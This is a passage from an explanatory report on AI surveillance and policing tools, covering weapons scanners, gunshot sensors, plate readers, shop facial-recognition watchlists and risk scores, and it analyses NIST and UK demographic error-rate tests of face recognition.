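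In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of falsely claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. The FTC cited a case from October 2022 in which a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. School officials responded by raising the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50 percent, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. The FTC did not specify in its announcement what the 50 percent is a share of. If it refers to students walking through, guards had to check half of them. Gizmodo reported that scanners also missed an off-duty police officer's gun but sounded an alarm for a student's lunchbox.

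The BBC reported that Evolv agreed to an order without admitting wrongdoing. The order bans unsupported claims about detection, false alarms and the use of AI. It also requires the company to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It sets no accuracy standard for the scanners, so a school may keep using one with a high false alarm rate as long as Evolv describes it honestly.

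Granite School District in Utah called its scanners an "effective deterrent" and said that fewer students had brought weapons since it installed them, though any visible search at the door might have had that effect. In Rockford, Illinois, which spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools, the machines found five knives but repeatedly gave alerts for laptops, according to NBC Chicago.

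A newer system, Wi-AI, had similar problems in 2026. It uses changes in Wi-Fi signals to look for concealed weapons. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes how Hempfield Area High School agreed to help train the system, then turned it off after it kept flagging binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The superintendent said its accuracy was "not near" the hoped-for 95 percent. Even at 95 percent, it could have raised 50 false alarms for every 1,000 students who walked in. CurvePoint, the developer, said that Hempfield was a test site and blamed "environmental challenges".

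Binders and water bottles caused problems for both products, although one senses objects with electromagnetic fields and the other with Wi-Fi signals. These problems can occur even when the training data is labeled correctly. The EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the FTC's complaint as saying that Evolv's scanners detect only metallic things, and plenty of school equipment is metallic. If a binder and a knife produce similar signals, the sensor's ability to distinguish them limits how much additional training examples can help.

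### Gunshot sensors and the prosecution of Michael Williams

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones on rooftops and lamp posts. When several pick up a bang, software calculates the location from the differences in arrival time and classifies the sound. A company employee listens to the recording and can overrule the classification before the alert goes to police.

On the night of 31 May 2020, someone shot Safarian Herring, a 25-year-old passenger in Michael Williams's car in Chicago. Williams, who was in his sixties, drove Herring to hospital, where Herring died two days later. Williams said the shot had come from another car. Police charged him with murder that August. Burke, Mendoza and colleagues found in their Associated Press investigation, *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence* (2021), that the prosecution relied mainly on silent security video of the car and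 a ShotSpotter alert. Police had no motive, weapon or eyewitness. Williams spent almost a year in jail before prosecutors told the judge they had too little evidence and the case ended.

His lawyers argued that ShotSpotter's software had first classified the sound as a firework and placed it about a mile from where prosecutors said the shooting happened, and that company employees later changed both the classification and the location. ShotSpotter denied altering evidence. It said that its first alert had given the correct location and that the later report was a routine, more detailed analysis. No court resolved the dispute because prosecutors withdrew the evidence before a hearing on its reliability.

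Whoever was right about the firework, even a perfect alert could only have shown that a gun went off near the car, not whether the shot came from inside or outside. The company did not promise to detect shots fired inside vehicles. The tool was meant for sending patrols to an approximate location, but prosecutors used it as evidence of who fired the gun.

Wrong classifications can be dangerous too. In January 2024, a Chicago officer answering a ShotSpotter alert fired at a boy who had been setting off fireworks, but missed, according to the city's police oversight office.

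Chicago's inspector general reviewed about 50,000 ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police documented evidence of a gun crime after roughly 9 percent of them. The other 91 percent may include real gunfire that left no evidence. ShotSpotter's advertised accuracy of 97 percent can miss false alarms, because it counts the errors that police report to the company, and officers who find nothing have little reason to report one.

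The inspector general also found that some officers had used an area's reputation for frequent alerts as part of their reason for stopping or searching people there. Chicago had put the sensors in the 12 police districts with the largest shares of Black and Latino residents. The microphones do not detect race, but the resulting stops fell mainly on Black and Latino residents. Nobody can test whether the sensors gave more false alarms in these districts than in white areas, because the white areas had no sensors. Chicago ended its contract in 2024.

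### Armed stops after number-plate alerts

Number-plate readers photograph passing vehicles, convert each plate to text and check it against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. In San Francisco in 2009, a reader on a police car misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7. The resulting number belonged to a stolen grey GMC truck, but Green, a 47-year-old Black woman, was driving a burgundy Lexus. Officers stopped her with guns drawn, made her kneel and handcuffed her before comparing her plate with the alert. According to the federal appeals court in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), an officer had waited behind her car at a red light and could have read the plate.

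Police can also stop the wrong vehicle when the system reads the plate correctly. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, drew their guns on Brittney Gilliam and four girls aged 6 to 17, made the children lie face down in a car park and handcuffed two of them. Gilliam's plate number matched one on the list, but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana. In both Green's and Gilliam's cases, a glance at the vehicle would have shown the mistake.

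In September 2025, another Colorado driver, Chrisanna Elser, received a court summons accusing her of stealing a parcel. Cameras had recorded her truck in the small town of Bow Mar around the time of the theft. The record was accurate, but it showed only that she had driven through. She had to assemble video from her own vehicle before police withdrew the summons.

Software that reads the characters on license plates has little opportunity to learn stereotypes about drivers. Race could still affect where police place the cameras and how many officers draw their weapons after an alert. The cases of Green and Gilliam are consistent with this, but establishing it would require records of how police treat white drivers after similar alerts.

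### Shop watchlists

Shops can put people on a watchlist without a conviction, an arrest or even a police report. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, ran live facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, security staff added people they suspected of theft or other wrongdoing, using stills from store cameras, photos from employees' phones and sometimes pictures from news reports. Managers pressed staff to add as many people as possible, and the list grew to tens of thousands of entries, many with poor photos. When the software reported a match, an employee received a phone alert with an instruction to follow the customer, tell them to leave or call the police. The alerts usually did not include the similarity score.

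The complaint describes thousands of false matches. In one store, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another, they called the police on a Black customer, although the person on the watchlist was, in an employee's words, "a white lady with blonde hair". Within five days, the system issued more than 900 alerts for one person on the watchlist, in over 130 stores across the country. A simple check of whether one person could have travelled between those stores in the time between alerts would have shown that the entry was useless.

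The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes the harm partly to poor photos and training and partly to Rite Aid's decision to use the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. According to the FTC, about 80 percent of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Customers in those areas would have faced more false accusations even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone, because more of their stores used it. The FTC also found that false matches were more common in stores serving mainly Black or Asian communities. This suggests a further problem, but since the FTC compared stores, differences in cameras or watchlist photos could explain some of it.

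In December 2023, the FTC banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and ordered it to delete the photos it had collected and any algorithms built from them. The FTC's main complaint was that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked how often it was wrong afterwards. Rite Aid rejected the allegations and said they concerned a pilot that it had run in a limited number of stores and ended more than three years earlier.

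In Britain, many shops subscribe to Facewatch, which runs a watchlist for retailers. The publicly known errors there have different causes. In 2024, a shopper whom the BBC called "Sara" was searched and told to leave a Home Bargains shop after the software matched her to someone else. In 2025, staff at two Home Bargains shops in the Manchester area turned Danielle Horan away because she was on the watchlist. Someone had reported her for stealing about £10 worth of toilet roll, but she searched her bank records and found that she had paid. The software had recognised her correctly, so a more accurate system would have been even more likely to flag her.

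In early 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London ordered Warren Rajah to leave. Sainsbury's apologised and said that staff had approached the wrong customer and that the technology had not failed. By that account, the case involved neither a false match nor a false watchlist entry.

Horan and Rajah both had to show that they had done nothing wrong, and because neither was charged, no court could clear them. Facewatch and its customers have not published a test of real shop alerts broken down by race. Such a test would also need to examine who is added to the watchlist, because many entries are based only on a guard's suspicion.

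### Police lists that score individuals

In 2013, Chicago police began to use the Strategic Subject List, often called the "heat list", to rank people by their risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or attacker. The pilot version looked at people who had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim. Later versions gave almost 400,000 people a score of up to 500, based on factors such as age at last arrest, previous arrests for violence and previous injuries from shootings, but not race.

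Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice* (2016) by comparing the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those listed were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a homicide or shooting, so the list had not protected them, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. To explain the arrests, the RAND team thought it more likely that detectives had used the list to look for suspects than that the list had identified dangerous people. If so, being listed would itself have made a person more likely to be arrested.

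Robert McDaniel's experience shows another way a score can bring about what it predicts. In 2013, police visited McDaniel, who was in his early twenties and had no record of violence, to tell him that he was on the list. He told The Verge that neighbours saw the visit and took him for an informant, and that people later shot him twice because of this. In the police data, he would count as a successful prediction. His explanation is hard to verify, but an accuracy test that only counted shootings could not detect such a case.

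Biased labels are a more serious problem here than in gun detection, where people can usually agree on whether a picture shows a gun. Nobody has a complete record of who has committed violence, so developers use arrests instead. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that using arrests can worsen racial bias, because the chance that police learn of a crime varies with race, sex and age.

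Suppose 10 percent of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a certain offence. Police patrol one heavily and arrest 40 percent of its offenders, but arrest only 20 percent in the other. The arrest rates will be 4 percent and 2 percent, and a model that learns these figures perfectly will rate the first neighbourhood's residents as twice as risky. Balancing the data so that both neighbourhoods contribute the same number of people would not help, because the rates would still be 4 and 2 percent. If police then send more patrols to the first neighbourhood, the gap in arrest rates will widen.

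Chicago stopped using the scores in 2019. The city's inspector general reported the following year that the scores were unreliable, that officers had been poorly trained to use them, and that the model had counted arrests that never led to a conviction. Predictions of who would be shot could be tested fairly by race, because hospitals treat shooting victims whether or not police arrest anyone. Predictions of who would be an attacker can only be checked against arrests, which the model also counted, so a test could find the scores equally accurate for Black and white people even though the scores and the test shared the same bias.

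People other than campaigners also object to individual risk scores. Jorgensen and colleagues asked 30 people in Britain, half of them police and the rest community representatives and academics, to assess 13 uses of AI in policing. All four groups that rated risk assessment and predictive profiling of individuals called it unacceptable. The groups that rated live facial recognition and crime hotspot mapping would have allowed both with rigorous checks. The organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on racial disparities, so the result does not represent police officers or the public in general. The participants objected to the premise of predicting reoffending, so a more accurate model would not have resolved their objection. The European Union's AI Act already bans some crime prediction based on profiling.

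### Cameras that label ethnicity or suspicious behaviour

Some software is designed to detect ethnicity from a person's appearance. In 2019, IPVM, a surveillance industry trade publication, found that the Chinese company Hikvision was advertising a camera that could tell whether a person was Uyghur, a member of a mostly Muslim minority in China, or Han, the majority. Hikvision claimed at least 90 percent accuracy and removed the page advertising the camera after IPVM asked about it. In 2020, IPVM published a report of a test by Huawei and the face recognition company Megvii that included a "Uyghur alarm". Huawei said it was only a test and had no real-world use.

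No independent test of these claims is public. Even if they were true, one label in ten could be wrong, and in a city with few Uyghurs most alarms would be for people who are not Uyghur. The correct labels would do greater harm, since they single people out for police attention because of their ethnicity. Gathering a larger and more varied set of Uyghur faces would make the system more accurate and more effective at profiling.

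Behaviour detection is meant to avoid this by analysing what people do, but it depends on how their behaviour is labelled. Two people watching the same clip would mostly agree on whether someone is "running" or "lying on the floor", but whether someone is "suspicious" is a matter of opinion. Norris and Armstrong, in *The Maximum Surveillance Society* (1999), observed British camera operators and found that they watched Black people between one and a half and two and a half times as often as their share of the population would suggest, often for no obvious reason. Software trained on clips chosen by such operators would learn some of their habits, even if every face were blurred, because clothing, posture and companions can all act as proxies for race.

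Experts' labels can also be unreliable. In 2013, the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the research behind a programme in which airport officers looked for behavioural signs of ill intent. It concluded that people detect deception from such signs no better, or only slightly better, than chance. Developers cannot train a reliable detector of ill intent on labels from people who cannot recognise it.

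London's transport authority avoided some of these problems in a trial at Willesden Green station in 2022 and 2023 by defining specific events for the software to detect, such as a person on the tracks. According to a 2024 WIRED investigation, the software produced more than 44,000 alerts, and some were plainly wrong, such as those that flagged children following their parents through the ticket gates as possible fare dodgers. The developers did not have enough examples of aggression to train a detector, so they used raised arms as a substitute, which could flag someone waving to a friend and would miss someone making quiet threats. The authority published no error rates by race, so outsiders cannot tell whether the alerts affected passengers of different races equally.

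## Tests of error rates by race, sex and age

Testers know who is in every photo, so tests, unlike case reports, can show how often face recognition software picks the wrong person and whether it does so more often for some groups than others. The largest demographic differentials (differences in an error rate between groups) are in false positives. These differentials vary greatly between products, and some recent software makes no errors for any group on good photos at a well-chosen threshold.

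### How testers compare groups

A tester needs photos of people whose identity, sex, age and ethnicity or country of birth are recorded. The tester then calculates the error rates separately for each group. The threshold should be the same for everyone, because a real system usually cannot adjust it for each person.

Many studies have ignored differences in false match rates between groups. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for NIST, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) criticised most academic researchers for fixing the false positive rate and comparing only the missed matches. If a researcher gives each group its own threshold, so that every group has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the results can't show any difference in false matches.

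The false match rate also depends on how a test pairs people. Random pairing produces few false matches, because many pairs are as easy to tell apart as a young Polish man and an elderly Nigerian woman. Grother and colleagues cite a US government study in which the false match rate was about 100 times higher when the two people were of the same age group, sex and race. The higher rate is more relevant to police work, because most of the wrong candidates a search returns are of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the probe image.

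### Why the two errors have different causes

Poor photography can raise false negatives for one group more than another. Dark skin reflects less light and may come out underexposed, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an awkward angle. Grother and colleagues found that Black people had the lowest false negative rates in US police booking photos, which use standard lighting. In hurried photos from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The software was the same in both cases, so the photos probably account for much of the difference.

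False positive rates differ between groups even when every photo is an excellent portrait. This happens when the software tends to give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs of strangers from another. NIST now attributes this to developers who do not train their algorithms on diverse data or train them to produce equal false positive rates. In its 2019 study, NIST ran each algorithm as the developer had submitted it and did not look for causes, so the study did not test this explanation.

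If an algorithm tends to give a group higher similarity scores, that group will have more false matches but fewer missed ones, so a low miss rate doesn't prove fair treatment. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, defended the best algorithms by pointing out that 17 of them missed no more than 0.49 percent of true matches for Black women and 0.85 percent for white men. Those miss rates are low, but they don't count false matches, the errors that lead to wrongful arrests. Grother and colleagues cite a study of four algorithms on booking photos that found more false positives and fewer false negatives for African Americans than for white people.

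### NIST's 2019 study

Grother and colleagues ran 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The photos came from US police bookings, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. The police records included race. For the other photos, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute for race, and chose 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

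False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the application photos, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest false positive rates and Eastern Europeans had the lowest. In the booking photos, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. With most algorithms, women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Children and elderly people had more false positives than middle-aged adults.

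Some algorithms developed in China, however, had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. This is evidence against the idea that East Asian faces are simply harder to tell apart. It suggests that training data matters, because Chinese developers probably train on more East Asian faces. But those developers may also differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

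Some developers, including the French company Idemia and the Japanese company NEC, had also submitted search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positive rates between groups. British police have since bought or used software from both companies. A claim that facial recognition is or is not biased is therefore useful only if it specifies the product and the threshold.

The study was about recognition, unlike the well-known Gender Shades study of 2018, which tested software that guesses a person's sex.

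### NIST's current one-to-one results

NIST has continued to test new algorithms and last updated its one-to-one table of differentials on 5 March 2025. For each algorithm, the table gives the lowest and highest false match rates among 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Each comparison uses high-quality portraits of two people from the same group.

The Federation of American Scientists used this table to compare women over 65 from West Africa with men from Eastern Europe aged between 35 and 50. It calculated that even the best-performing algorithm made 358 times as many false matches for the women. The rounded rates it gives, about 1 in 50 and 1 in 15,000, produce a ratio of 300, so the exact rates must be somewhat further apart. NIST's own example, another algorithm made by the company Innovatrics, had a similarly large gap, with a false match rate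 of about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, a ratio of about 220.

NIST set the threshold in these tests to give an overall false match rate of 1 in 33,000. Even the Polish men had twice that rate, probably because the overall figure includes pairs of people who look nothing alike. A buyer who relied on the overall figure would underestimate the risk of confusing two people of the same age, sex and origin.

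The 358-fold ratio compares the two most extreme of 50 groups, so it exaggerates the typical gap. The Federation's averages for the ten best algorithms are more moderate:

- People from West Africa had about 23 times as many false matches as Eastern Europeans.
- Women had about 4.6 times as many as men.
- People over 65 had about 2.9 times as many as people aged 20 to 35.

Estimates for small groups are also noisy, and dividing one by another makes the noise worse. If a visa photo is filed under the wrong name, the tester may count a correct match as a false one, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation privately that the company sees a gap of only about 1.5 times between racial groups in practice, but the Federation gives no data to support this.

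#### What a large ratio means when both rates are low

The ratio between two groups' error rates does not show how many people the errors affect. If one group has two errors in a billion comparisons and another has one, the twofold gap hardly matters. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* makes this argument about one algorithm in the 2019 study. The algorithm's false match rate was 0.1 percent for Black women and 0.025 percent for Black men. These rates were 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men, but the trade association stresses that neither exceeded 0.1 percent.

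Low error rates are much less reassuring for a face search than for unlocking a phone, because the risk of a false match grows with the size of the gallery. By the formula given earlier, a search for a Black woman who was not in a gallery of 1,000 Black women would produce at least one false match 63 percent of the time. For a white man absent from a gallery of 1,000 white men, the figure would be about 10 percent. Police would normally choose a higher threshold for a search, which would lower both figures but not necessarily close the gap. The rate of 1 in 50 for elderly West African women is not low even for a single comparison.

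The make-up of the gallery also affects the result. When groups have different false match rates, the approximate FPIR for a person from group *i* is:

FPIR*ᵢ* ≈ *n*₁ × FMR*ᵢ*₁ + *n*₂ × FMR*ᵢ*₂ + …

Here *n*₁ is the number of gallery images from group 1, and FMR*ᵢ*₁ is the rate at which the software falsely matches people from group *i* with people from group 1. In an example from NIST, a gallery has 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between two women, 1 in 10 million between two men, and zero between a woman and a man. The FPIR is then about 20 percent for women and 0.8 percent for men. If police search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, they get about 200 false positives for women and 8 for men, although only a fifth of the gallery is female.

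#### Results for searches

NIST also tests searches directly, with a gallery of about 728,000 border photos. It sets the threshold so that 0.2 percent of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a false match. For one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was roughly 40 percent, about 200 times as high. For another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The gallery had more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but this explains less than half of the 200-fold gap.

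Developers can reduce these gaps, but many have not. The Federation looked at eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST's one-to-one tests. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced their gaps by race, sex and age. SenseTime's had grown, and the other four companies had mixed results. Overall accuracy improved throughout, so improving accuracy does not always reduce the gaps.

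### The software that searches Britain's Police National Database

In December 2025, the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. The 401 volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people. The gallery held about 30,000 police custody photos from each of six groups. Error rates differed greatly between those groups, which the overall rates given earlier do not show.

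At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR was 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4 percent for men and 9.9 percent for women. The table shows the FPIR for each group at four thresholds.

| Group | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
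| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

The FPIR also varied with age. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 5.2 percent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 percent for those aged 42 and over.

The ratio between two groups' error rates can grow while the number of errors falls. Black women had about five times the FPIR of white women at a threshold of 0.70 and about 100 times at 0.80, even though their own rate was much lower at 0.80. The exact ratios at 0.80 are unreliable. The rate of 0.04 percent for white people has a standard error of the same size, as would be expected if a single volunteer accounted for all the false positives. The gap itself is not in doubt, since a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

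#### The 99 percent figure

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99 percent of searches if that person is in the gallery. This fairly describes one kind of accuracy but doesn't show the gap between racial groups. At a setting of 0.80, the software found 98.7 percent of white people, 99.2 percent of Black people and 99.4 percent of Asian people, so true matches alone would suggest that it worked equally well for all three groups.

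The summary also acknowledges that the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It does not state the threshold police use, but a true-match rate of over 99 percent fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, between one in ten and seven in ten searches for Black women who were not in the gallery returned somebody else. The only limiting circumstance is that the culprit must be missing from the gallery, which police cannot know in advance. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

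Raising the threshold to 0.90 would have removed every false positive in the test, but the software would then have found 99 percent of Asian men and only 83 percent of Black men. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a better compromise on these photos, as it missed few people and kept the FPIR to 1.2 percent or less for every group.

#### Who appears on the candidate list

When a search returns a list of fixed length, anyone who is not in the gallery gets false matches. Grother and colleagues therefore consider differences in false positive rates between groups immaterial in such searches, where the outcome depends on the people who review the list. The list is equally long for every group, but innocent people in one group may still get higher scores than those in another, and a reviewer who sees the scores may be swayed by them.

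The National Physical Laboratory also examined the top-ranked candidates in searches for people who were not in the database. With equal numbers of searches for each of the six groups and no threshold, 20 percent of the top candidates were Black women and 13 percent were white men. At a threshold of 0.70, 37 percent were Black women and 4 percent were white men.

Police do not search for equal numbers of people from each group, so the laboratory also adjusted the searches to match arrests. At 0.70, white men then made up 29 percent of the wrongly returned top candidates and Black women 9 percent. The laboratory concluded that who is searched for can affect the outcome more than the software's bias does. But white men accounted for 69 percent of the arrests and Black women for only about 1 percent, so Black women still made up a far larger share of the wrong candidates relative to their share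 of searches. The shares of wrong candidates would change again with the real gallery, which does not contain equal numbers from each group.

### The replacement algorithm

The test used a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026.

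The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and nearly the same gallery. The lowest score for two photos of the same person was 3,981, and the highest for two different people was 3,051. At any threshold between these values, the software found everyone who was in the gallery and returned nobody for those who were not, so error rates did not differ between groups.

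The groups differed outside that range. At a very high threshold of 7,727, the software found 90.2 percent of Black women and 95.3 percent of Black men. At a threshold of 2,010, the FPIR was 9.1 percent for Black women, 3.6 percent for Black men and 3.2 percent for white women. Overall, the FPIR at 2,010 was only about twice as high for Black people as for white people (6.6 against 3.5 percent), compared with more than a hundred times as high for the Cognitec software at a threshold of 0.80.

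This is a large improvement, but a perfect score in a test of this size does not guarantee perfect results in use. If *n* independent searches produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). For all 3,914 searches for absent people, that is about 1 in 1,300. For the roughly 600 searches for Black women, it is about 1 in 200, and possibly higher, because the searches used repeated photos of only 60 women. The wide gap between 3,051 and 3,981 is more reassuring than the number of searches alone.

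The real gallery is also about 100 times larger, with some 19 million images. The difference in size may matter less than for many products, since Grother and colleagues found in 2019 that the false positive rates of Idemia's search software hardly changed with gallery size. Poor probe images are a different risk, because they could lower the scores of true matches.

### Live systems in London and elsewhere

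In Mansfield's 2023 test of the live NEC software, the results similarly depended on the threshold. The table shows how many volunteers the software falsely matched at least once to the list of 178,000 images as they walked past the cameras. White people made 45 percent of the walks, Black people 29 percent and Asian people 26 percent.

| Threshold | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
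| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

The difference between ethnic groups was statistically significant at a threshold of 0.56 but not at the default of 0.60. Mansfield recommended that police use 0.60 or higher where possible.

Mansfield also estimated false alert rates for a more realistic watchlist of 10,000 people, with the mix of groups found in Metropolitan Police arrests. At a setting of 0.60, the estimated rates were about one in 4,300 for Black men, one in 4,600 for Asian men and one in 4,700 for Black women, and below one in 10,000 for white men and women. At 0.56, the rate for Black women rose to one in 920, compared with one in 5,800 for white men. False alerts at the default setting would therefore be rare for everyone, but probably more common for Black people and Asian men.

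In March 2026, the National Physical Laboratory published a test of another live system, Corsight Apollo 4, using the same street footage. The laboratory judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55. At 50, the result depended on the size of the police watchlist. With a list of 18,000, the estimated false alert rate for Black women was about 1 in 375, well above the limit of 1 in 1,000 that police guidance suggests, and the system failed. With a list of 1,800, the rate fell to about 1 in 3,700 and the system passed.

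### The dispute over "no statistically significant" bias

After Mansfield's test, the Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reported no statistically significant difference between the groups at some settings, and "no demographic performance variation" in retrospective searches. Big Brother Watch (2023), a campaign group, said the test confirmed "significant race and sex biases" that police could use settings to mitigate.

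By the usual convention, a difference between groups' error rates is statistically significant if a difference at least that large would arise less than 5 percent of the time when the groups' true rates are equal. If a difference is not significant, the true rates may be alike, or the test may have recorded too few errors for even a large difference to reach significance.

In the Corsight test, a threshold of 55 produced only seven false alerts, from three people: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. The published rates imply that the woman caused five of the seven. The difference between ethnic groups was not statistically significant. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts from ten people, none of them white, and the difference became significant. The software was the same at both thresholds, so it probably still tended to confuse some groups more than others at 55 but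 made too few errors for the test to measure this.

The same doubt applies to the NEC software at 0.60, where none of the seven people falsely matched was white. If false matches were equally likely on every walk, the chance of all seven being Black or Asian would be about 1.5 percent (0.55 to the power of 7). This is a rough check, and striking patterns are easy to find in data after seeing it, but it is hard to read the result as evidence that the groups were equal. In the same test, the software recognised Black women on 83 percent of their walks and everyone else on 90 percent. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance was 5.1 percent, just above the 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance.

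Larger tests can produce enough false matches to compare groups. For its 2019 study of booking photos, NIST compared about 3 million pairs of different people in each group, so even a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 300 errors per group. The British tests involved hundreds of millions of comparisons but used only 401 volunteers, so a few people with easily confused faces could change the result for their whole group.

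The police reasonably argue that if a threshold makes false alerts very rare, few people of any group will be wrongly stopped, even if the software remains biased. Mansfield treated a system as fair in practice on similar grounds. This supports using a high threshold, but rare errors can still affect some groups more than others.

The statement about retrospective searches is weaker because it rests on the perfect result described earlier, which covers only searches for people in the gallery. Among searches for people not in the gallery, Mansfield found scores of 0.56 or above for 11 Black, four Asian and two white volunteers. The scores therefore varied by group, which the test of true matches could not show.

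Big Brother Watch was right about race at low thresholds, but the test gives little support for its claim about sex. At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 16 women and 17 men. Later tests of other products support that claim better, because they found higher false positive rates for women.

#### Why an average can mislead

An overall error rate depends on the demographic mix of the people tested. At a match threshold of 0.70, the Cognitec software returned a false match in 34 percent of searches for people who were not in the database when each of the six groups had equal weight. The figure fell to 15 percent when the National Physical Laboratory weighted the groups to match the population of England and Wales, because white people, who had a low error rate, then made up most of the searches. A representative sample is therefore the right choice for predicting the total number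 of errors, while a balanced sample is better for finding out which groups they affect.

NIST advises operators to set the threshold based on the group with the highest false positive identification rate (FPIR). This protects that group better than a threshold based on the average, but it causes more missed matches for everyone.

### What tests on good photos leave out

The British retrospective tests used photos with about 200 pixels between the eyes and the face in focus and fully visible, while a still from a shop camera may be blurred, badly lit and taken from above. NIST's 2019 study used no surveillance footage or internet photos either. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best algorithm at matching booking photos missed about 1 in 500 matches when searching with those photos and about 1 in 30 when searching with pictures from a kiosk camera, and a kiosk picture is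 still much better than many crime-scene stills.

Critics have faulted NIST for testing on ideal images. NIST replies that false positive rates differ between groups even on those images, so the gap can arise without poor photos. Poor photos may widen or narrow the gap, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says researchers have not fully measured this effect. The Federation sees some evidence that the gap grows as recognition gets harder. The question is hard to settle because very few large collections of poor photos have reliable records of each person's identity and ethnicity.

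The categories also leave people out. The National Physical Laboratory's Asian group combines Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds, so there is no separate rate for East Asian people, who had some of the highest false positive rates in NIST's tests. The laboratory also published no separate rate for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity. NIST's results by country of birth give little information about error rates for a Black person born in Detroit or London, whose ancestry and photos may differ from those of someone born in Nigeria.

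## The demand for representative training data

Many people blame these gaps in error rates on the photos used to train the software, and call for training data with more faces from the groups it misidentifies more often. The demand became widely known through a 2018 study of software that does not identify people.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photo whether a person is male or female. They first checked two photo collections that researchers already used for such tests. People with lighter skin made up 79.6 percent of one, a US government collection of 500 public figures, and 86.2 percent of the other. Only about 22 of the 500 public figures were darker-skinned women.

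Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries where women held a large share of the seats and most people had either very dark or very light skin. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale. The researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". The table shows each product's error rate in spring 2017.

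| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Differences in photo quality between the countries probably do not explain the gap. The South African portraits had consistent lighting and included people of many skin types, and all of Microsoft's errors on them involved darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that a lack of darker-skinned women in the training data was one possible cause of the errors, but the study could not show this because the companies did not disclose that data.

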